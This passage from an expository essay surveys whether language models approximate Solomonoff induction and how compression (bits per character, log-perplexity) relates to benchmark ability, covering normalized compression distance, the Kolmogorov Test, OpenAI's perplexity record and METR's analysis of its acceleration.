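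The latest JEPA results concern control. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains feature prediction and action selection together. Compared with earlier JEPAs, this raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps. It also made planning 32 times faster. This is rapid progress, but the comparison is with other JEPAs, not with a pixel-based planner.

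Some recent systems combine the two approaches. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) agrees with LeCun that methods working on pixels typically learn less abstract features. But it also describes joint-embedding hybrids that reconstruct small patches, which improves results on tasks that need an output for every part of the image. The paper's own method replaces the single predicted feature with a latent-variable model that can represent several possible outcomes. This brings probabilities back into the JEPA, but over features rather than pixels.

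## Experiments on how close real compressors come to the shortest program

A network can compress data by learning which symbols tend to follow which, or by finding the rule that generated the data. The codelength alone rarely shows which it did, but on some data the two methods give very different codelengths. The bytes from 0 to 255, in order, take 2,048 bits. Gzip relies on repeated strings and unequal byte frequencies, so it cannot shorten a sequence in which every byte occurs exactly once. The Python expression bytes(range(256)) produces the same sequence from 17 characters, or 136 bits. A harder case is a million digits of pi, which take 3.32 million bits with a code based on digit frequencies but only a few thousand as a program.

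Since K(x) is uncomputable, nobody can measure how much longer a compressor's output is than the shortest program for an ordinary file. Researchers either substitute a real compressor for K or use data generated by known programs.

### Normalized compression distance

If two files have much in common, one of them helps to describe the other. The normalized information distance expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

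max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

Normalized compression distance, or NCD, replaces K with C, the length of an ordinary compressor's output:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where xy is one file followed by the other. The numerator is roughly the extra space that the second file needs once the compressor has processed the first. In an illustration by Hurwitz and colleagues, the strings ababa and babab compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 bytes together, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. The string abcefg takes 5 bytes alone and 8 together with ababa, which gives (8 − 4)/5 = 0.8.

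NCD works on any sequence of bytes and needs no hand-designed features. Researchers have used it to sort texts by topic, group DNA sequences and detect malware. Hurwitz and colleagues found in their tests that compression-based classifiers were competitive with conventional methods, and much better on malware. Design choices changed accuracy by up to 62 percentage points.

In the best-known result of this kind, published in 2023, Zhiying Jiang and colleagues classified texts by finding the labelled examples with the smallest gzip distance. They reported that this beat BERT, a pretrained neural network, on five datasets unlike BERT's training data. Ken Schutte then found that their code looked at the two nearest examples and counted an answer as correct if either had the right label. Under that rule, random labels on a task with two equally common classes would score 75% instead of 50%. With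 ordinary scoring, much of gzip's advantage disappeared. Schutte also found that one dataset had the same texts in its training and test sets.

Even where the method works, gzip's output can be much longer than K, because gzip searches for repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes. The information distance between a random 40-kilobyte file and an exact copy of it is nearly zero, but by the time gzip reaches the copy, each matching passage is out of range. The pair takes 80 kilobytes, so the NCD is 1, as if the files were unrelated. A better compressor does not always help. Hurwitz and colleagues warn that language models give unpredictable results with NCD, probably because two texts joined end to end look unlike anything in the training data.

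### The KoLMogorov Test

In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models a sequence of bytes as a list of numbers and asked for the shortest program that outputs it. The natural sequences were 128-byte pieces of Wikipedia text, recorded speech and human DNA. The researchers made synthetic sequences by running random programs in a small language they designed, so each of these sequences has a known program. The language has functions that start a sequence, such as a range of rising numbers, and others that reverse, repeat, filter or merge sequences.

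A program counts as correct only if it reproduces the sequence exactly within five seconds. If it fails, the compressed file contains the raw sequence instead. One extra bit records whether the file contains a program or the raw sequence. A wrong program therefore cannot improve the compression score. Decoding needs only the programming language, not the model that wrote the program.

The table gives the percentage of sequences that each model reproduced. The last column is the size of the correct synthetic programs divided by the size of gzip's output for the same sequences, so a value below 1 means the programs were smaller.

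| Model | Speech, 16-bit | Speech, 8-bit | DNA | Text | Synthetic | Size relative to gzip, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.6 | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 69.5 | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder 8B | <0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 92.5 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's scores on natural data overstate its ability to compress. Yoran and colleagues examined samples of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama 405B and found that over 95% of those for natural data just spelled out the input, often in a roundabout way, compared with 20% of those for synthetic data. Most errors came from misusing an operation, such as repeating a number too many or too few times. Asking the Llama models to reason first changed little, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did about as well as GPT-4o.

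Failure on the natural data is weak evidence that a model missed a rule, because 128 bytes of speech may have no program much shorter than the bytes. The synthetic data is more informative, and SeqCoder, a Llama model that the researchers trained on a million pairs of programs and sequences, compressed it to 38% of its size. That beat both gzip and a language model with arithmetic coding, even without counting the language model's weights. A network can therefore learn to find programs instead of only predicting symbols. But SeqCoder was trained on the same distribution, and its programs used a compact code designed for the language they were written in, whereas the other models wrote Python that was compressed with gzip.

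Longer inputs made the task harder, even though they should favour programs by spreading a program's fixed overhead over more data. On 8-bit speech, Llama 405B's accuracy fell from 47% for 16 bytes to 14% for 128. Over the same range, gzip's output shrank from 97% of the raw size to 62%, and it reached 40% on a full megabyte. All the models in the table date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, which write much better code.

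### Networks trained on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict the output of programs without seeing the programs, whereas SeqCoder learned to write them. A network that perfectly learned to predict the outputs of a universal machine fed coin flips would predict like Solomonoff's M. The ordinary training loss is enough because the weighting by program length comes from the data.

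The experiment needed limits, so the researchers used a simple language with seven instructions, stopped each program after 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 output symbols. The predictor stays universal even if the coin flips are not fair, so they could choose a distribution over programs that produced interesting ones 137 times as often. They trained each network on 64 million sequences.

Nobody can calculate M, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on M's loss. They took the program that generated each sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and computed the codelength from the probability of drawing the shortened program. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, without access to the programs. This is less impressive than beating M would be, because many programs can produce the same output, and M adds up all their probabilities while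 the limit counts only one.

A second test used data from random sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. A method called context-tree weighting computes the best possible predictions for this data by averaging over all sources of this type. The largest Transformer matched it almost exactly, which is good evidence that networks can learn to average over many hypotheses. A predictor that had found the rule behind a sequence would also work on longer sequences, but the Transformers failed when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of the 256 used in training. LSTMs, an older kind of network, did better at this length.

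Training on program outputs also made transformers slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

### Wan and Mei's argument

Language models train on text written by people, not on the output of random programs. Even so, Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary training approximates M and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. Their argument has four steps:

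1. Encode a text x with the language model and arithmetic coding. The codeword, the number of decoding steps and a random seed form a program that restores x and then continues it. The model itself is built into the universal machine.
2. Add up 2^-length over the programs for all possible seeds. The sum, M̄(x), cannot exceed M(x), because M counts these programs and all others.
3. Lower training loss shortens the codeword, so M̄(x) rises towards M(x).
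4. For long texts, the ratio of M̄ for a text with one more token to M̄ for the text so far is the model's own next-token probability, times a factor that is the same for every token. After normalization, the model therefore predicts like M̄, and so approximately like M.

The construction is valid, but its last step requires M̄ to be close to M, and a rising lower bound may stop far below M. Suppose x is a million digits of pi and the model cannot calculate them. Then M̄(x) is less than 2^-3,000,000, while M(x) is at least 2^-L, where L is the length of a program that calculates them, only a few thousand bits. Given enough of the early digits, Solomonoff's predictor would find the rule, but the model would keep predicting at chance level.

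The derivation also works for any predictor. Even a model that gives every token the same probability has its own M̄ and makes the same predictions as that M̄. So the derivation doesn't show that language models are special without separate evidence that M̄ is near M. Wan and Mei also report that text classification improved when prompts included examples that were difficult for the model. This result fits their theory, but it also fits simpler ones in which difficult examples contain more new information.

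Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that minimizing cross-entropy only makes a model match its training distribution, and that nothing in the loss favours short programs. They accept that a network could still learn to favour short programs, and that Wan and Mei's programs are a legitimate part of M. They report that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that M̄ is close to M.

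Their first experiment tests whether shorter codes lead to the right rule. They chose 48 sequences from 11,250 simple rules, gave each method the first 16 bits of each, and had it predict the next 64.

| Method | Correct bits | Next-bit loss | Rule recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| small Transformer | 54.4% | 6.89 | 0% |
| context-tree weighting | 53.8% | 0.81 | 2.1% |
| all matching rules, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.70 | 16.7% |
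| all matching rules, short programs favoured | 65.4% | 1.81 | 10.4% |

Context-tree weighting had a far lower loss than the Transformer but predicted the continuation no better, so a shorter codelength does not necessarily bring a model closer to the rule. However, the method with the lowest loss also made the best predictions. Favouring short programs, the defining feature of Solomonoff induction, did worse than treating all matching rules equally. The comparison with the Transformer is also uneven, because the Transformer learned from 16 bits alone, while the two methods that weighted rules had a list that contained the answer.

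### Twenty-six language models as digit predictors

Zenil and colleagues then turned to real language models. They defined a class of 177,591 programs that output the digits 0, 1 and 2. The class contains constant sequences, repeating patterns of up to five digits, and rules that compute each digit from the previous one or two. A program that repeats 1 forever takes 3.58 bits to describe, and a rule based on two previous digits takes 20.43 bits, so the simplest programs get about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex. Because the class is finite, one can calculate its weighted mixture exactly.

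The main test uses the earlier result that a mixture needs at most log2(1/w) more bits than a component of weight w. The component here is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far. With three possible digits, the code assigns probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 3/2) to a digit that has appeared k times in the first n places. A mixture that includes this code with weight 0.10 needs at most log2(10) = 3.32 more bits than the code alone.

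The researchers recorded the next-digit probabilities of 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on many streams of digits. Every model exceeded the 3.32-bit limit on its worst 24-digit stream, where the best model used 4.5 more bits than the KT code, the median 36.5 more and the worst 128 more. The KT code needs at least 5.6 bits for 24 digits, and giving all three digits equal probability takes 38.0 bits, so guessing uniformly uses at most 32.4 more bits than the KT code. The median model's excess was larger, which means it confidently predicted wrong digits.

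But the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight of 0.10, which Zenil and colleagues chose. Solomonoff's mixture also contains the KT code, with a weight that depends on the length of a program for it. If that program takes 100 bits, a perfect Solomonoff predictor may need about 100 bits more than the KT code, and the median result would be well within that margin. Breaking the limit therefore rules out only the mixture with the chosen weight, and Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a looser limit.

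A gap that grows without bound would be stronger evidence against Solomonoff-like behaviour. On streams of 256 digits, the gaps of the three models nearest the limit settled at between 7 and 13 bits. The gaps of three others kept growing, though more slowly than the stream. This counts against Solomonoff-like behaviour in those three, but no finite stream can prove that a gap grows without bound.

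A second test checked whether any weighting of the 177,591 programs could produce the models' predictions. In 80 of 91 cases no weighting could, because the models gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs produces. Solomonoff's predictor would also fail this test, because it includes programs outside the class.

The format of the input matters too. The digits appeared without spaces or explanation, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 to add up to 1, which discarded 83% of one model's original probability. The three models whose gaps settled also put the most probability on other tokens. In a related measurement of how strongly predictions favoured simple programs, one model family seemed to improve steadily with size, but most of the trend disappeared when a space followed each digit.

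Bare strings of digits are also rare in training text, and the results of Li and Teng allow a nearly ideal predictor to fail badly on rare material. The failures on digit streams are therefore compatible with a good approximation on average, but they are not evidence for one.

### Frontier models and short programs

Two of the same researchers, Ozelim and Zenil, ran a larger test that included models up to GPT-5.6 (*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, 2026). They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a very simple machine. Each model saw up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to give the output for a new input. The ideal answer comes from discarding every program that contradicts the examples and weighting the rest by length.

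After eight examples, the best models answered 92% of the questions correctly and the average model answered 62%. The ideal predictor needed five examples to get everything right. Many errors looked like pattern-matching. Exact copies of an output from the examples made up 41% of all wrong answers, and 70% of those given after eight examples. As models saw more examples, they also went from a right answer to a wrong one once for every two times they went from wrong to right.

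The models' probabilities were much worse than their answers. Of 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the ideal probabilities than a rule that always gives equal probability to 0, 1 and the end of the string. Larger models gave more correct answers but were no closer to the ideal probabilities. Part of the gap comes from the test. When models continued a string, the end-of-string symbol accounted for 89% of the gap. The selection of tasks had also removed the shortest strings, so the ideal predictor gave too much probability to endings. But even when only the choice between 0 and 1 was scored, 69 of 80 runs did worse than equal probabilities.

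The models had no information about which machine or weights the researchers had chosen, so a gap may reflect different assumptions instead of poor reasoning. Li and Teng show that if program lengths on two universal machines differ by up to c bits, a predictor trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's can have an average extra error of order c + 4^c × η, where η is its excess training loss. The factor 4^c is already above a million when c = 10.

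### Models that write and run code

A next-digit test doesn't measure what a model can do with a code interpreter. To predict the thousandth digit of pi directly, a network has to calculate it in a fixed number of layers or have it stored in its weights. A model that can run code needs only to write a short program. Given a sequence to compress, it can compare each candidate program's output with the data and keep the shortest program that reproduces it, so extra attempts never lengthen the result.

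Zenil and colleagues accept that their measurements do not cover such systems. They describe recent frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models, and they say that what purely statistical models lack is the ability to construct and test programs. Their result therefore concerns a model's raw predictions, and a model that predicts poorly may still be good at proposing programs.

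In a small experiment in The KoLMogorov Test, Yoran and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter SeqCoder model the result of running each line of its program before it wrote the next. Accuracy rose from 6.5% to 8.7% on 64-byte sequences of speech features, but fell from 86.6% to 75.9% on synthetic data. The model had trained only on correct programs, so its training included no examples of repairing a mistake, which is the main use of such feedback.

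## Comparisons across language models: compression and ability

We can measure how well a language model compresses text and how well it answers questions, regardless of whether it relies on statistics or on rules. We can then check across many models whether those that compress better also answer better. Such comparisons cover knowledge, programming and mathematics, which few controlled experiments do. They need a measure of compression that is fair to models that tokenize text differently.

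### Bits per character

Developers usually report a language model's loss as log-perplexity per token on text or code held out of training. This is the cross-entropy in natural logarithms, averaged over the tokens (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

A model's average loss per token depends on the size of its tokens. Suppose models A and B encode the same phrase of 20 characters. Model A splits it into five tokens and uses 3 bits for each, or 15 bits in all. Model B splits it into four tokens and uses 3.5 bits for each, or 14 bits. Model A has the lower loss per token, but model B produces the smaller file.

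Bits per character (BPC) removes the problem by dividing the total codelength by the number of characters T instead of the number of tokens:

BPC = (1/T) Σ log2(1/Q(token | earlier tokens)).

Model A needs 0.75 bits per character and model B needs 0.70. Bits per byte works the same way and gives nearly the same figure for English, because most English characters take one byte.

Both measures still depend on the text. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, on news articles that appeared a year after the models' release. The models needed 0.80, 0.66 and 0.60 bits per byte, respectively, compared with 3.03 for gzip. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, the largest model needed 1.87. Two models are therefore comparable only on the same text. These figures exclude the size of the weights, which is reasonable when measuring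 what a trained model can do rather than how small an archive can get.

### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public language models. Nineteen were general-purpose, nine specialized in code and three specialized in mathematics. For each of three areas, the researchers collected text for the models to compress and chose benchmarks to measure ability.

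| Area | Text to compress | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| programming | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, the mathematics part of MMLU |

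The study used texts from June to October 2023, the newest available, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them. It gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens, because a longer context shortens the code but does not help with short benchmark questions. It tested only base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into an assistant, because that training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text.

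Average benchmark scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and the line's predictions were typically off by 3.1 percentage points. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95. Mixtral and Jamba also fitted the line, although their designs differ from an ordinary Transformer's.

Individual benchmarks also followed the pattern, with correlations of −0.951 for TriviaQA, −0.890 for MMLU and −0.881 for HellaSwag. Average accuracy on HellaSwag was above 80%, which left little room for differences between models. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its correlation strengthened to −0.930 when the models compressed textbooks instead of web pages.

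The correlation between compression and benchmark scores was much weaker when the text had little to do with the task, as with web pages and mathematics benchmarks, or code and knowledge benchmarks. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone.

Huang and colleagues overstate the relation when they call it a "universal principle". They concede that it may not hold for long contexts or for weaker models in which an ability has not yet appeared. The 31 models are also not independent cases. Meta made ten of them, and within a family the larger models usually compress better and score higher. The correlation cannot separate the effect of compression from that of size or training data.

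Part of the correlation between compression and ability may also come from how the study measured ability. For MMLU, the researchers showed each model a question without the answer options and counted the most probable option as its answer. The most probable option has the shortest code, so this test compares codelengths. The programming benchmarks are scored by running the programs the model writes, and their correlations with compression were at least as strong, which suggests that scoring by codelength does not explain the overall result.

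A model can also score higher on a benchmark without compressing better. To detect leaked questions, Huang and colleagues averaged each model's loss over the 20% of tokens to which it assigned the lowest probability. An unusually low average suggests that the model has been trained on the question. By this test, the three Qwen models had probably been trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, including some of MATH's test problems. The researchers excluded these models from the mathematics correlation, where they scored above the fitted line. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line on two programming benchmarks, perhaps because they were trained on private data for such tasks. The researchers had no available method for checking this, so they kept those models in.

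### A straight line or a curve

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) examined code models again, using tests in several programming languages and a new collection of code from GitHub. Every base model first received a little extra training in the answer format, so that the scores would reflect ability more than familiarity with the test. The relation between bits per character and ability was logarithmic.

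On a logarithmic curve, going from 0.8 to 0.4 bits per character raises the score as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2, so the same reduction in bits per character raises the score more as models improve. A short stretch of such a curve is almost straight, which may be why the earlier study found a linear relationship. Whether the relationship is linear or logarithmic matters mainly for forecasts about models that compress much better than those tested.

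Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with published methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten benchmarks rather than by codelength, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured the models whose training data most resembled it. The newest data reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and the newest methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Better data can thus raise scores a great deal. It may also lower the loss on a test text, either by making the model better in general or by resembling that text.

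### OpenAI's log-perplexity record

The best-known recent record is the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published so that developers could agree on shared limits for AI progress. He describes pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data, as "training a compressor". *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

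The test data are held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns are calculated from them. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
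| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 50–51% |

The steps look small, but they add up over a long file. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 saves about 216 bits per thousand tokens.

OpenAI's models got better at mathematics as their codes got shorter, but this does not show that 0.76 is a threshold. Over the same years, networks also grew larger, data and later training improved, and OpenAI matched abilities to losses only after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

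Nobody knows the entropy of this code either, so the distance to the best possible model is unknown. If the entropy were 0.60 in the same units, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the excess above it. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. The others are comparing laboratories, connecting the figure to practical evaluations, and accounting for progress outside pretraining.

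### METR's analysis of the acceleration

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity data for 13 models since GPT-3.5, described in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

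The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The steep part covers less than a year, and a straight line fits the earlier part poorly. Most of the early decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being almost three years apart.

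METR also found no matching break in two indices that combine many tests of ability, its own and the Epoch Capabilities Index. If loss tracked ability closely, both indices should have accelerated. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. They present this only as a possible explanation, in a research note that had less review than METR's reports.

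The acceleration may also reflect catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within months. If so, the steep trend might not continue.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared, not the levels.

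### Later training and ability at fixed perplexity

Base models are trained further after pretraining, and much of this training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) regards pretraining loss as an excellent research tool but stresses that the loss does not depend on this later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from Anthropic's comparison of loss with a capability index.

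| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. It scores above GPT-4o, the other model here that is not a reasoning model. This fits the earlier finding for base models, although two models are weak evidence.

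The timing of progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of ability began to improve faster when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Reasoning models had a trend two to three times as steep as other models, yet OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in that period. In 2026 loss began to fall faster, without a matching change in the ability indices. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

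Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much progress is not reflected in the loss. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with public weights, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The formula predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for tokenizer differences. It accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

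At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Compression and ability therefore remain related, but codelength alone leaves a large part of recent progress unexplained.

Release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training aimed at particular benchmarks, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of any one change. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. It might also change if developers could no longer improve pretraining and instead put all their effort into later stages of training.

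### Tokenizers and test data

OpenAI's figures are averages per token, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that compressed it as well as GPT-4 would have a log-perplexity of 1.01 instead of 0.91. Real progress could then appear as a flat stretch in the record, and the break in 2026 would look sharper than it was. Measuring bits per character would resolve this because the result doesn't depend on how many tokens the code is divided into.

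The held-out dataset is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and comes from one codebase. Critics suspect that newer models do well on it partly because their training included more code. Ivanov's results make this somewhat less worrying, because log-perplexities on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, correlated strongly. But results on single datasets sometimes agreed less well, and OpenAI's results come from only one. The training data may also contain near-copies of the held-out files, because software projects reuse a lot of code.

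A model's loss can even become arbitrarily high with little effect on its abilities. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite log-perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it could still solve almost any problem. Larsen and colleagues use this example to show how a company could evade a limit on perplexity. They add that it may be hard to decide what counts as evasion, since a new tokenizer or a training objective other than next-token prediction could also raise perplexity.

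### Why the result does not carry over to images, audio and video

Even within text, the correlation between compression and ability weakened when the compressed material did not match the tasks. The mismatch is greater between pixels or sound samples and most questions about the world than between web pages and mathematics problems.

Facts also make up a larger share of the codelength in text than in images. At 0.6 bits per character, a 100-character sentence takes 60 bits. If it ends in a name that takes 6 bits to encode under a model that hasn't learned the relevant fact, a model that has learned it could save up to a tenth of the total. In a photograph, as in the earlier example of animal labels, the bits that identify the object are a tiny share of the codelength, so two image models could differ greatly in what they recognize and still have almost the same codelength.

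A language model also answers benchmark questions by predicting text, and its loss measures how well it does this. An image model needs a probe, a prompt or further training before anyone can test its abilities, and the result depends on that choice.

Comparing image or video models the way Huang and colleagues compared language models would require codelengths from many developers' models on the same new files. Generative adversarial networks do not provide codelengths. Latent diffusion models can provide them for their latents, but each autoencoder produces different latents, just as each tokenizer produces different tokens. Dividing by the number of pixels does not make these codelengths comparable, because the autoencoders also discard different amounts of detail.
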